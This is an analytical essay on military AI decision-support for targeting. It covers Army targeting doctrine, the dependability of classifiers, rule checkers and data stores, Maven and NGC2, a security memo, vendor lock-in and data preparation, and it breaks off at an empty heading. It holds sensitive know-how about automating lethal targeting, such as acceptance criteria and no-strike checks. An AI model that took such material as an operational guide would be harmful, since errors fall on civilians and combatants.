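# Military AI that combines learning components, rule-based reasoning and large data stores: complexity, dependability and trust

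## The three components and what they add to command and control

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander understands a situation, decides and directs forces. For a long time, understanding the situation was mostly clerical work. Scouts, radio operators and sensors reported, staff officers plotted the reports on a map, and the commander judged what they meant. Computers later took over much of the plotting, message traffic and firing calculations. Armed forces are now adding software that learns from examples, such as a program that picks out vehicles in drone images. They are pairing it with software that draws conclusions from written rules, and supplying both with large stores of sensor, intelligence, map and logistics records.

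The result is usually a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person decides. Products in the field, such as the US military's Maven, blend the learning component, the reasoning component and the data store. Describing the three separately is still useful because they fail in different ways, and a commander can't tell from a single recommendation which one is least reliable.

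### Targeting by hand and by rule

Targeting is a good example of how the work is divided. The US Army's field manual *Army Targeting* (2023) sets out a cycle of four functions: decide, detect, deliver and assess. Responding to a target can mean firing artillery or jamming a radio. The functions overlap in practice, and the manual does not treat them as a rigid sequence.

*Decide* comes before anyone has found a target. The intelligence officer leads the staff in studying the enemy, the terrain, the weather and the civilian population, and works out which assets the enemy commander cannot do without. A working group under the fire support coordinator, who is the senior artillery commander, turns this into a ranked list of the targets whose loss would most help the friendly plan. The group also drafts standards for accepting a report as a target, and a table of how and when to attack each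 kind of target. A military lawyer advises, and the commander approves all of it.

In *detect*, a collection manager turns the commander's questions into specific things to look for and matches drones, radars and reconnaissance units to them. Analysts at the headquarters combine the reports from these sensors and units. An artillery officer who sits with the intelligence staff then checks whether each detection is on the list, how high it ranks and whether it meets the standards. If the identification is too uncertain, the collection manager sends another sensor to look. If the detection passes these checks, the intelligence staff pass it to the people who plan fires.

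The manual also requires two separate judgements about a target. In vetting, intelligence staff assess whether the information behind the target is accurate, without considering the law. In validation, the commander approves the target once the staff have checked it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. An image classifier can help with vetting but not with the legal part of validation.

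In *deliver*, the operations officer directs a particular unit or weapon against the target on the artillery staff's recommendation. Somebody has to check that the chosen weapon is still available and in range, and the staff have to estimate the harm to civilians. The commander has final approval but may delegate it. In *assess*, the intelligence staff collect information again and judge what the attack did. Their findings go back to the working group, which may recommend a second attack or change the list. While a drone is photographing wreckage, it is not finding new targets.

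People do most of the correlating in this scheme. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes the manual version at its worst, in which staff go through sensor data by eye, separate sections keep the radio intercepts and logistics reports to themselves, and officers reconcile it all in briefings while the enemy moves. Pfaff calls this picture an intentional straw man and grants that the Army has already improved on it, but it shows the work that the new components are supposed to take over.

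Some of the cycle already runs on explicit rules, and the standards for accepting a report are the best example. In the US Army manual's illustration, the reported location of an enemy artillery battery can be off by up to 150 metres if cannon artillery will make the attack, and by up to a kilometre if attack aircraft will. However good the source, staff must also verify any report older than the target's "dwell time", which is how long doctrine expects the target to stay in one place. A report that meets the standards counts as a target, while one that falls short is only a suspected target, which somebody must confirm before any attack.

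An officer can apply rules like these by hand, and a program can apply them faster. Engineers call that kind of program deterministic. *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Johnson, 2021), a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, gives the usual meaning, which is that a traditional system produces a predictable output for a given input and given conditions. A tester can work out the right answer from the specification and compare it with the program's output. The program can still be wrong. If a firing program is given the wrong grid reference, it will compute a precise solution for the wrong place. But the fault repeats, and an engineer can trace it to a line of code or an item of data.

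### Learning, reasoning and stored data

Johnson divides artificial intelligence into two types. Explicitly programmed systems hold the knowledge of human experts as a long series of if-then rules. Trained systems get their behaviour from large sets of example data and then apply it to new data in operation. (Johnson counts both as AI, which may surprise readers who have only met the word applied to the trained type.)

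The learning component is trained, usually on images that people have labelled. An algorithm adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the software's outputs mostly match the labels. The software can then take a new image and output a label, a position and a confidence score, which is a number expressing how likely the label is to be right. The score looks like a probability, but developers have to measure whether it behaves like one.

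The military uses such software in the detect function. *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023) draws on two years of observing exercises in which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps added it to an existing targeting process. The software took in sensor data, generally imagery, and predicted whether a designated object was present and where.

Software can go through far more imagery than a room of analysts, but it also changes which images the analysts see. If the classifier marks a bus as a launcher, an analyst who opens the image can catch the mistake, but if it misses a real launcher, nothing prompts an analyst to look. Misses are therefore much harder for headquarters staff to notice than false alarms, and staff who judge the software by what appears on their screens will tend to overrate it.

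Johnson describes AI systems as nondeterministic, a term that does not strictly fit all of them. An image classifier that its developers have frozen after training returns the same score for the same image, apart from small rounding differences, so it is as deterministic as the firing program. But it has no specification from which anyone could have predicted that score. Nobody has defined what a launcher looks like in terms of pixels, so a tester has no right answer for an arbitrary image until someone looks at the image or visits the site. Running the same test twice will not expose this problem. Systems that keep learning in service are unpredictable in a further way, as are those that choose their outputs partly at random, as many language models do.

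The reasoning component is Johnson's explicitly programmed type. It applies a set of rules to a set of facts and outputs the conclusions that follow, ideally with a record of which rules it applied. One military use is to check a proposed target against the lists that limit attacks. US forces keep two such lists, both of which are easy to translate into rules. The no-strike list contains objects protected by the law of war, other international law, the rules of engagement or other considerations. The restricted list contains valid targets that carry conditions, such as a ban on daytime strikes or a requirement to use a particular weapon.

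The great advantage of rules over a trained network is that people can inspect them, but inspection only helps if the reader is careful. An example of deductive reasoning in targeting from Pfaff's monograph contains an error that peer review missed: all supply trucks have three axles and travel in convoys; these trucks have three axles and are in a convoy; therefore they are supply trucks. The conclusion doesn't follow, because troop carriers might also have three axles and travel in convoys. The sentence introducing the example uses a different premise, that *only* supply trucks have three axles, which does support the conclusion. A program with the faulty rule would predictably label every three-axle convoy a supply convoy and keep a clear record of its reasoning.

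The data store takes in sensor feeds, intelligence reports, maps, and records of units and supplies. When queried, it returns the records that match, with links to related ones. Pfaff, following an unpublished study by Joseph O'Callaghan, sorts the contents into three layers. Foundational data, such as national mapping and policy documents, change slowly. Contextual data bring together what a headquarters needs to understand its own operation. Situational data come straight from sensors and weapons. To connect the layers, analysts create one entry for each real object and file everything about that object there. This lets military staff correlate information from different sources. If a drone image and a radio intercept are both filed under the same vehicle, staff can see that they are related without having to confer.

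The two records may not belong together. A person or program decided that they concerned one vehicle, and if that decision was wrong, every later query returns the error as fact. In the manual process, the two sections might have disputed the match.

### An invented headquarters

An invented example, not based on any real unit, operation or product, shows how the three components work together. A division headquarters is searching for truck-mounted missile launchers, which come out of hiding to fire and then move again.

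Drones send images, and intercept teams send the times and approximate positions of radio transmissions. All of this goes into the data store, where each record should include its provenance (where it came from, when, and what anyone has done to it since). A classifier marks possible launchers in the images and gives each a position and a confidence score. The store links each mark to any transmissions from about the same place and time.

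The system then applies its rules. The first ones compare the position with the protected sites on the no-strike list, which in this invented area include a hospital and a water plant. Others check the report against the acceptance standards, which require that the position is accurate enough and that the time since the sighting is shorter than the dwell time for a launcher. The last group searches for a weapon that is available, in range and suitable.

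A targeting officer then receives a recommendation showing the image, position, score, linked transmissions, result of each rule and suggested weapon. The officer can take it forward, reject it, or ask for another look from a drone. If the officer takes it forward, the commander, or someone the commander has delegated this power to, must still approve the attack.

Suppose, in the same invented case, that the classifier has marked a mobile crane as a launcher. The crane is far from the hospital, its recorded position is accurate, the sighting is ten minutes old, and a rocket battery is in range. Every rule passes, and the officer gets a recommendation with a column of ticks beside it. None of the ticks is evidence that the object is a launcher, because the rules take the classifier's label as given. An officer in a hurry could easily read the column as corroboration, but it shows only that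 a strike on this spot would be permissible and feasible if the classifier is right.

The fault can instead lie in the stored data. Suppose the classifier marks a real launcher and the rules work exactly as written, but a clinic moved into the next building last week and nobody has updated the list. The commander should still refuse the recommendation, even though both pieces of software worked correctly.

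### Dependability and trust

Dependability is the standard computing term for this quality. A 2004 taxonomy by Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr defines it as the degree to which users are justified in relying on a system's service, and divides it into five attributes. Reliability is the continuity of correct service, and availability is readiness to provide it. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, and maintainability is how easily engineers can modify and repair the system.

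In the invented headquarters, some of these attributes can fail while others hold. If jamming cuts the link to the data store, availability suffers even though nothing is wrong with the classifier. If an intruder deletes the hospital from the no-strike list, the system loses integrity and probably safety, though every screen looks normal. The attributes can also conflict. Maintainability lets engineers retrain the classifier every week, but each new version may be less reliable.

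"Correct service" is hard to apply to a learning component. In the taxonomy, service is correct when it matches the function described in a specification. That works well enough for the rule checker, which has failed if it clears even one target inside a protected area. But nobody expects the classifier to be perfect, so a single missed launcher proves little. Its requirement has to be an error rate over a stated range of conditions, and somebody has to defend the choice of those conditions.

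Dependability is a property of the system, while trust is an attitude of the person using it. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a shorter companion to the monograph, separates trust from trustworthiness, the properties that would warrant trust. Here, trust means a person's willingness to rely on a system whose behaviour that person cannot fully check, and trustworthiness means whatever about the system justifies that willingness. The distinction matters when answering Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, who asked "How do I trust this system?" in 2020, when he commanded the XVIII Airborne Corps. Taken literally, his question is about his own attitude, and a confident briefing might be enough to change that, but a commander needs to find out whether the system is trustworthy.

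Pfaff and colleagues say that trust in this setting should require the system to produce the intended effect at least as well as people working without it, to do so consistently, and to do so for reasons people can understand. A neural network, the usual kind of image classifier, can meet the first two conditions in testing and still do badly on the third.

Staff may trust a system that is not trustworthy, or distrust one that is. Pfaff and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a classifier trained only on summer images, which becomes more likely to make mistakes when it meets half-hidden targets in winter. To extend the example, suppose the invented headquarters begins using such a classifier in June. By September it has a good record, and the staff have stopped opening the images behind its high-scoring marks. When it snows, the software and the staff's trust in it are unchanged, but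 it is no longer trustworthy for this use. After some bad weeks, the developers retrain it on winter images and test it properly, and it does well. Although the software is now trustworthy, the staff no longer trust it. They go back to searching by eye, which is slow, and miss launchers that the software would have found.

So trustworthiness always depends on the use and its conditions, and a good record stops being evidence when those conditions change. Pfaff's commentary relays an argument from John Zerilli and colleagues that an AI system may be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people who rarely see it fail stop watching for failures. The June-to-September half of the story illustrates this. A worse classifier wouldn't necessarily be safer overall, since someone would still bear the consequences of its extra errors.

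Pfaff proposes assessing how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its environment, rather than assessing the machine. He argues that a record of accuracy suits a classifier, because an operator can in principle check whether the vehicle was a tank, but suits plans and predictions of enemy intent badly, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available. He is right that success or failure depends on the whole arrangement, as the crane and the clinic both suggest. Accuracy is still a largely suitable standard for the launcher search, though, since a launcher either was there or wasn't. It is also hard to see how a headquarters could judge the fit of the whole arrangement without first knowing how often the classifier is wrong.

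A commander should therefore want appropriate reliance from the staff, rather than more or less trust. Appropriate reliance means using an output when it is good enough for the decision at hand and setting it aside when it is not. The same mark on the same image may be enough to justify sending a second drone but not nearly enough to justify firing a rocket. Army doctrine already treats human and sensor reports this way when it separates targets from suspected targets. The US Army manual's criteria for this distinction concern location error, the size of the enemy activity, whether it is moving, and the age of the information. They do not include a classifier's confidence score, so a headquarters that wants to use one has to work out for itself what score is good enough under what conditions.

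## Mapping the system and its hidden dependencies

To decide what confidence score is good enough, a headquarters must know where the score is used. In the invented headquarters, it appears on the targeting officer's screen. A rule may also send a second drone depending on the score, and an intelligence analyst may be counting high-scoring marks to estimate how many launchers the enemy has left. These uses tolerate different errors, and whoever set the threshold may have known of only one of them. Drawing a diagram of the system is the easiest way to find the others, and it should be done before anyone tries to judge how dependable the system is.

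### Drawing the map

The easiest way to map the system is to work backwards from one recommendation. An engineer asks which component produced each item on the screen and what that component needed, and repeats this until every line on the map ends at a sensor, a person or a file that somebody typed. The map lists each piece of software with its supplier and its version number, since two units may be running different versions. Wherever someone makes a decision, the map should also record what that person can see that the software did not supply, how much time they have, and whether they can stop the next step.

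Most of the problems arise in the connections between components rather than within them. The table lists some of these connections for the invented launcher search, with the assumption behind each.

| Output | Next user | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Drone image | Classifier | The camera resembles the ones that took the training images |
| Label and position | Rule checker | The object is a launcher, and it is where the mark says |
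| Radio intercept | Data store | The transmission came from the same vehicle |
| No-strike list | Rule checker | Somebody has entered last week's changes |
| Weapon status | Rule that picks a weapon | The battery has not moved or run out of rockets |
| Strike assessment | Later training data | The analyst identified the wreckage without relying on the original label |

Testing each component alone would miss all the assumptions in the right-hand column, because they concern what happens between components. The map also shows where seemingly separate results depend on the same source. In the invented example, the officer sees separate ticks for distance from the hospital, accuracy of location and range of the weapon, plus a linked radio transmission. All four use the position that came with the classifier's mark, so an undetected 400-metre error in the drone's navigation could make all four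 wrong.

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, propose a more formal method for people who certify naval weapons. The analyst breaks the work into tasks, lists the abilities each task requires, and colours a table to show how well a person or a machine can supply each ability. Tracing routes through the table then shows which tasks have a backup and which have a single point of failure. Nagy and Miller admit that the colours are subjective, and their worked example is a delivery robot rather than a weapon.

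They also describe a dependency that most people would leave off the drawing. A ship's crew downloads new data for a weapon over a poor link. The connection drops several times, the checksums that should reveal a damaged file are lost, and the crew wrongly believe they have a good copy. Every later firing depends on this update, even though updating the weapon isn't part of firing it.

If safety evaluators rate a function as critical, somebody has to check its code meticulously, which is impractical for a trained network. Nagy and Miller suggest adding human involvement, which lowers the rating and removes the requirement. This makes the weapon safer only if the person can tell when the software is wrong. An officer who approves a column of ticks without opening the image would count as human involvement on paper but wouldn't catch any errors.

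Even a good map of the system leaves many possible failures to examine. Nagy and Miller multiply 31 possible causes of failure by at least 15 weapon functions to get 465 combinations. Their printed list has 13 functions, which would give 403. Both figures include only cases where one cause affects one function.

### The Maven Smart System

Outsiders can map only part of Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco deliberately leaves out technical details because US forces were using the system.

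The version she describes takes in data from many sensors, including commercial and military satellites. Users choose which image-recognition algorithms to run, and the software highlights images for analysts to review. It then passes strike requests through the chain of command to a firing unit, and stores the damage assessments afterwards. What users see depends on their role and security clearance, so two officers discussing the same target may have different information.

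Probasco counts at least 21 companies that worked on Maven, and her interviewees put the number as high as 70. A contractor called ECS Federal brought software firms in and out of the project, Palantir became the main supplier of the user interface and workflow software, and the MORSE Corporation ran continuous testing. At times, two cloud providers and several makers of vision algorithms worked on the same job. The companies worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, so a diagram of Maven could be out of date in three months.

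The faults she reports are modest. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also rightly switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall, but someone elsewhere who doesn't know that an algorithm is off may see nothing on the map and conclude that nothing is there.

Maven has spread widely since those exercises. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about the project, said in an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command uses it and that it supports US operations against Iran. Evidence from one corps working closely with its own developers may not apply to commands that received the system later.

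Probasco writes that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the Iraq War targeting cell that many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did it with roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff.

She gives no footnote for either number and does not say how anyone measured performance. Her evidence is a visit to one exercise and interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors, many of whom had helped to build the system. The conditions also differed, since the corps was shooting at practice targets while the Iraq cell was fighting a war. The two headcounts may not cover the same work either. If the 2,000 included people who gathered and processed intelligence, a fair comparison would add their counterparts outside the corps's cell, as well as the company engineers who sat beside the soldiers. Pfaff, who watched the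 corps's experiments for four years, cites this passage but says only that the work once took "significantly more people". A large saving is plausible on this evidence, but a hundredfold one is unproven.

### Next Generation Command and Control

More information is public about Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's replacement for its separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace. *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, describes four layers, each with its own program manager. The application layer holds the tools soldiers use. The data layer supplies those tools with data from a common source, and the Army expects to run machine-learning services there. Below them are the infrastructure layer (computers and cloud storage) and the transport layer (radios and satellite links). The Army requested $3.3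 billion for fiscal 2026, only about a tenth of it for the top two layers.

The Army began with two command and control prototypes. Anduril's was in the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin's, in the 25th, ran on hardware from an earlier upgrade. Williams (2026), in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*, reported a plan to bring the two divisions together under Anduril's lead. By October the Army had chosen nine more companies to write applications, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*. The applications will run on a common data baseline from Anduril, Palantir, Raft and Striveworks, which Anduril will keep refining under a contract worth up to $1.8 billion. Quinn (2026), in *Army Eyes Broad NGC2 Rollout After Successful Prototype Campaign*, reports that more than 60 companies are involved.

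Pfaff describes a series of exercises in which the network grew from one firing system and one command node to three firing systems and six nodes. If any node can direct any firing system, the number of possible pairings rose from one to 18. More connections are coming. In the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, an official who helps choose new equipment says that the first question about any sensor is now "does it talk to NGC2?" The question is sensible, but each sensor connected to NGC2 is also a new source of error for every application that reads its data.

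In late 2026 the system was between prototype and general use. In *Army leaders*, a statement of 29 July, the U.S. Army declared it ready to scale after a large exercise in the Californian desert, while the general commanding the 4th Infantry Division called it "functional but not optimized". Lawrence (2026) reported in September, in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, that one corps was already giving up an older network for it. Ceder (2026) reports in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* that the commander of I Corps hoped to have it throughout his formation by the end of fiscal 2027 but told reporters that this depended on resources.

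GAO's main criticism is that the Army had no schedule naming the units to be equipped after 2027 and no estimate of the whole effort's lifetime cost. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, so old and new equipment will be used together for years. Nobody has yet listed the combinations, and each one needs its own dependency map.

The same audit summarises an Army evaluation of a test in January and February 2026. The evaluators were positive about all four layers but noted that the test had not stressed the communications to full capacity. They left it to later events to examine how the data layer and the cloud interact when links are jammed or intermittent. An enemy would attack that dependency early, so the results of those later tests matter a great deal.

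#### The security memo of September 2025

The best-documented faults concern security. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo that Pomerleau quotes in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. It reported "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Chiulli judged that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access. Reuters made that phrase public in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025).

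Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* reports that any authorised user could reach all the data, that the system kept no log of what users did, and that several applications from outside companies had serious vulnerabilities. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, replied that the Army had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, according to the Reuters text in The Sunday Guardian.

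These replies may all be accurate, since early reviews are meant to find such faults and a year of development has followed. But the replies come from the organisations responsible for the system, and the later Army evaluation that GAO summarises still listed a vulnerability review as a future task. Palantir's reply also does not resolve the memo's main concern. Chiulli's warning covered both the platform and the third-party applications on it. When many applications share one body of data, an intruder who gets in through the weakest one may not need a flaw in the platform.

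The missing log also makes the system harder to map. Without a record of who has been reading a classifier's output, engineers have to ask around to find out which people and programs use it.

### How layers add complexity

Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, warn that AI systems often add to the complexity they are supposed to handle, and that the causes of their failures may be hard to detect or predict. The best explanation of how this happens comes from outside the military, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), where D. Sculley and colleagues draw on their experience at Google to describe why software with trained components is so expensive to maintain.

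Their central principle is that changing anything changes everything. A trained model learns how much weight to give each input in the presence of all the others, so when one changes, the weights on the rest are no longer right. The same goes for whatever people have built on top of the model, so even an improvement can do harm. Suppose the invented headquarters can check 50 marks a day, and its classifier puts 40 above the threshold. Developers install a better version that finds more real launchers and puts 90 above the threshold. Staff now have no time to check 40 of them, a problem that testing the classifier would not reveal.

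Sculley and colleagues also describe "undeclared consumers", people or programs that use an output without its owner's knowledge. The analyst who estimates enemy strength by counting marks is one. If the developers stop the classifier from marking the same vehicle twice, the count falls, and the analyst may report that the enemy is withdrawing.

A system's outputs can also influence its own later data through feedback. The headquarters sends drones to places that were marked earlier, so most new images come from those places. If the developers retrain the classifier on these images, it gets better at finding launchers in areas the staff already watch but learns little about the woods where nobody has looked. Pfaff treats the return of data from action to the wider system as a strength because it lets the force learn. This is true, but the returning data also carries errors. The military faces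 a further problem that Google's engineers did not, which is that an enemy may notice where the drones go and park elsewhere.

Speed makes all of these harder to correct. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous systems. He argued that serious accidents are to be expected where parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and the system is tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. In the launcher search, the classifier mistakes a crane for a launcher, but this error is harmless as long as an officer has time to open the image.

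Enthusiasts for military networks usually want to remove that time. In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, Osborn (2026) claims that NGC2 has cut the path from sensor to weapon from minutes to milliseconds, although elsewhere in the article the figure is seconds. No person can decide anything in milliseconds, so that figure can at most describe the machines' share of the work. In Probasco's paper, Army leaders describe a more concrete goal of choosing or dismissing a thousand targets in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work without breaks and each target needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

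Perrow's pessimism has critics. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, 1991) describes organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that run complex and tightly coupled operations with remarkably few accidents. Their crews do this by practising constantly and having extra people watch for errors, but a cell that has shrunk to 20 has few extra people.

#### Counting the configurations

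Each part that can vary multiplies the number of configurations the system can be in. Suppose the invented headquarters and its subordinate units are using 3 versions of the classifier, because one brigade missed an update and another is trying out a new release. They also use 4 rule sets, one for each allied contingent's restrictions. Each of the five data feeds (drone images, radio intercepts, changes to the no-strike list, weapon status and weather) may be up or down, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The system can then be in 3 × 4 × 32 = 384 configurations.

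Many of these configurations will behave alike, and some will never occur. But the count also understates the possibilities by treating each feed as either working or not. If each feed could also be running late, there would be 3 × 4 × 243 = 2,916 configurations. A late no-strike list is arguably worse than a missing one, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

Restricting what can vary leaves the commander with far fewer configurations. If every unit has to run the same classifier version, the number falls from 384 to 128. If the system also makes no recommendations without the no-strike list and the weapon status, only three feeds can vary, and 1 × 4 × 8 = 32 configurations remain. These restrictions reduce flexibility, but they make the system easier to understand than documentation does and leave far less to test after each change.

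#### Johnson's factors

Some of the complexity comes from the decision itself and would exist without any software. Johnson lists ten factors that contribute to it: uncertainty about the situation, how fast the situation changes, the time available, how people take part in the decision, the number and spread of resources, the number of missions, the ease of getting training data, the presence of adversaries, the margin for error and the severity of the consequences.

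She uses them to compare military tactics with civilian uses of AI. She finds advertising, loan approval and medical treatment relatively straightforward because data is plentiful, the situation is fairly stable, and a patient can often get a second opinion. Shipping routes and self-driving cars are harder because conditions change quickly, although a late ship does less damage than a car crash. She considers military tactical decisions extremely complex in every respect.

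The ratings are her judgement rather than measurements, and doctors may be surprised to find diagnosis at the easy end. "Military tactical decisions" is also too broad a category to rate, since it covers sending a second drone as well as firing a rocket. The factors are more useful for comparing decision points on a single map. (Training data is the odd one out, since a launcher search would be no simpler for the officer if somebody found more photographs.)

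#### Complexity taken out of the staff's work

Automation also removes complexity, which is a serious point in its favour. Manual methods have hidden dependencies of their own. A Lawfare review of Manson's book describes how Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who later ran Project Maven, worked in Afghanistan a few months after the attacks of September 2001. He kept the names of targets in Excel tables and drew the links between people in PowerPoint. Nobody had a map of that system either, and anyone who corrected a name in the table would have to correct it separately in the diagram.

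A shared data layer can also reduce the number of connections. Engineers have to maintain 45 links if each of 10 systems connects directly to every other, but only 10 if they all connect to one common layer. This is a good reason to build something like NGC2. However, a fault in the common layer can reach all 10 systems, whereas a fault in one of the 45 direct links would affect two.

Pfaff points out that these systems lighten people's work by moving it elsewhere, and that moving it introduces complexity. The targeting officer's job really is simpler on an ordinary day, but the engineers and contractors who maintain the data and the models have more to understand than before. Probasco's staffing figure counts only the people in the cell, so it doesn't show whether the total work has gone up or down. But if 20 people really are doing what once took many times that number, they cannot go back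 to the old methods when the system fails.

### Dependence on suppliers

In both Maven and NGC2, many companies compete to supply individual products, but there is much less competition to supply the platform or data baseline those products depend on. Maven's managers could give several companies the same task and compare the results, but replacing the platform that the other products plug into is far harder. Nine companies are writing new applications for NGC2, and all of them depend on the common data baseline. Palantir helped to build that baseline and also supplies Maven's main interface. The Army's new training simulation will also run on Palantir's Foundry software, according to UA.News' *US Army to launch NGC combat simulation system in July*.

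The U.S. Army (2026) expected lower administrative costs and faster delivery when it combined its purchases of Anduril's commercial products under one contract in March. Having fewer suppliers can also reduce the number of interfaces between different companies' software. But an outage, price rise or legal problem at one company can then affect several systems at once, possibly including the simulator staff would use to practise responding to the problem.

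How easily the military could switch vendors depends on who owns the software. The Wikipedia article *Project Maven* says that Palantir kept the rights to its core platform, while the government obtained the rights to the Maven-specific logic configured on top. The government could in principle take that logic to a competitor, but it would have to adapt and retest it, because logic written for one platform rarely runs unchanged on another.

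A dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, made the risk public. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon held that the law, rather than a supplier's terms, should limit military use.

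The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened to keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

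A disagreement about contract terms, not a technical failure, put Claude at risk across the whole department within days, and removing it would have been slow. Reuters reported in March that Palantir had used Claude in building some of Maven's workflows and would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace it. A map that listed only Maven's direct contractors would have missed this dependency, because Anthropic's model reached the system through Palantir. For each supplier, the map should therefore also name the companies behind it, the terms that limit use of their products, and the time needed to replace and test them.

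## Preparing and protecting the data

Data from outside the system needs as much checking as the software, because a classifier or rule checker will usually return a normal-looking result even when its input is wrong. Preparing and protecting the data means finding it, recording where it came from, cleaning and labelling it, linking records about the same object, setting expiry dates, controlling access and checking for tampering, roughly in that order.

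### Finding data that resembles the war

In *War Machine Learning*, a University of Turku doctoral dissertation, Vasankari (2026) argues that data is both the main constraint on military machine learning and the biggest opportunity to improve it. He draws on six of his publications, most of them co-authored, which cover sonar images, naval tactics in coastal waters, reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator), federated learning, generative AI and the reliability of autonomous systems. He assesses this work with an adapted version of CRISP-DM, an industry framework that covers the stages of a data project, from defining the problem to preparing the data, building a model and putting it into service.

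Poor-quality sensor data made the models in the sonar study fail. In the reinforcement learning research, a shortage of realistic simulators and operational data made it hard to transfer what the software had learned to the real world. For generative AI, armed forces depended on commercial models that did not match their needs.

Vasankari's conclusion is broader than these findings. His "data ecosystem" includes policymakers' expertise, governance, operator feedback and shared infrastructure as well as the records themselves, so most failures count as data problems. Bad data held back several projects, but this does not prove that data matters more than factors such as radio links or procurement. The sonar study supports a narrower claim, that a capable model can fail on poor sensor data, which is reason enough to prepare the data first.

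Even good-quality data can be unrepresentative, meaning it differs from what the system will meet in use. Launchers, for example, are hard to photograph because the enemy hides them, so the pictures developers can get tend to come from parades, exercises and clear days.

Suppose the developers in the invented headquarters test their classifier on images from the same collection they used for training, in which 90% of the launchers stand on open ground and 10% in woodland. The classifier finds 95% of the launchers in the open but only 50% of those among trees, so its overall score is 90.5%. In the war, the enemy keeps 80% of its launchers in woodland. The same classifier now finds 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59% of them. (Engineers call a difference like this between training and use distribution shift.)

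The overall score hid this weakness, but a separate score for each kind of terrain would have revealed it. Developers can look for gaps even earlier by counting their images for every combination of terrain, season, camera and time of day. If a combination has no images, nobody knows how the classifier will perform under those conditions. Once the system is in use, the best evidence comes from launchers that fire. Staff can use the time and place of each firing to check whether a drone had already photographed that place without the classifier marking anything.

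### Provenance, cleaning and labels

Software should record provenance when data arrives, since people rarely reconstruct it well afterwards. For a drone image, the record should include the camera, the time, the position and its likely error, the original file, and every later change and who made it. For a written report, it should include the original source and any earlier report that the new one repeats.

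Staff need to follow this trail backwards to find out why the system holds a record, and forwards to find everything that relied on a record that turns out to be false. In 2005 a US presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction described a case where the forward trail was missing. US intelligence issued a notice in May 2002 that an Iraqi defector was a fabricator, but his claims about mobile biological weapons facilities reappeared in a national estimate that October and in Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council the following February.

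Intelligence services have good reason to strip provenance out of reports, because it can expose an agent or a secret sensor. They can give each source a meaningless number instead. An analyst who sees the same number on two reports then knows that they share a source without learning what it is.

Cleaning mostly means converting records to common formats. Suppose the intercept team in the invented headquarters logs local time, which is three hours ahead of the universal time the data store uses. A report stamped 12:00 local time is already three hours old when the store's clock reads 12:00, but the store treats it as current. This mistake shows up as a constant gap between the times two sensors record for the same events. Cleaning can also do damage if an engineer deletes everything unusual. A record of a fuel tanker parked far from any road may be a typing error or a sighting of a disguised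 launcher. Keeping the raw records alongside the cleaned ones lets someone else re-examine the deleted entries.

Labelling deserves more care than it usually gets. A model learns to match the labels people give it, so a crane labelled "launcher" trains it to identify cranes as launchers. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets.

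Having two people label each image separately reveals doubtful cases, provided that they can also answer "cannot tell". The record should include the basis for each label, because a site visit is much better evidence than a second look at the same blurred picture. Known decoys need their own label. Labelling them "launcher" would train the classifier to mistake decoys for launchers, and discarding them would leave it with no examples of the difference.

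### Three layers and the links between them

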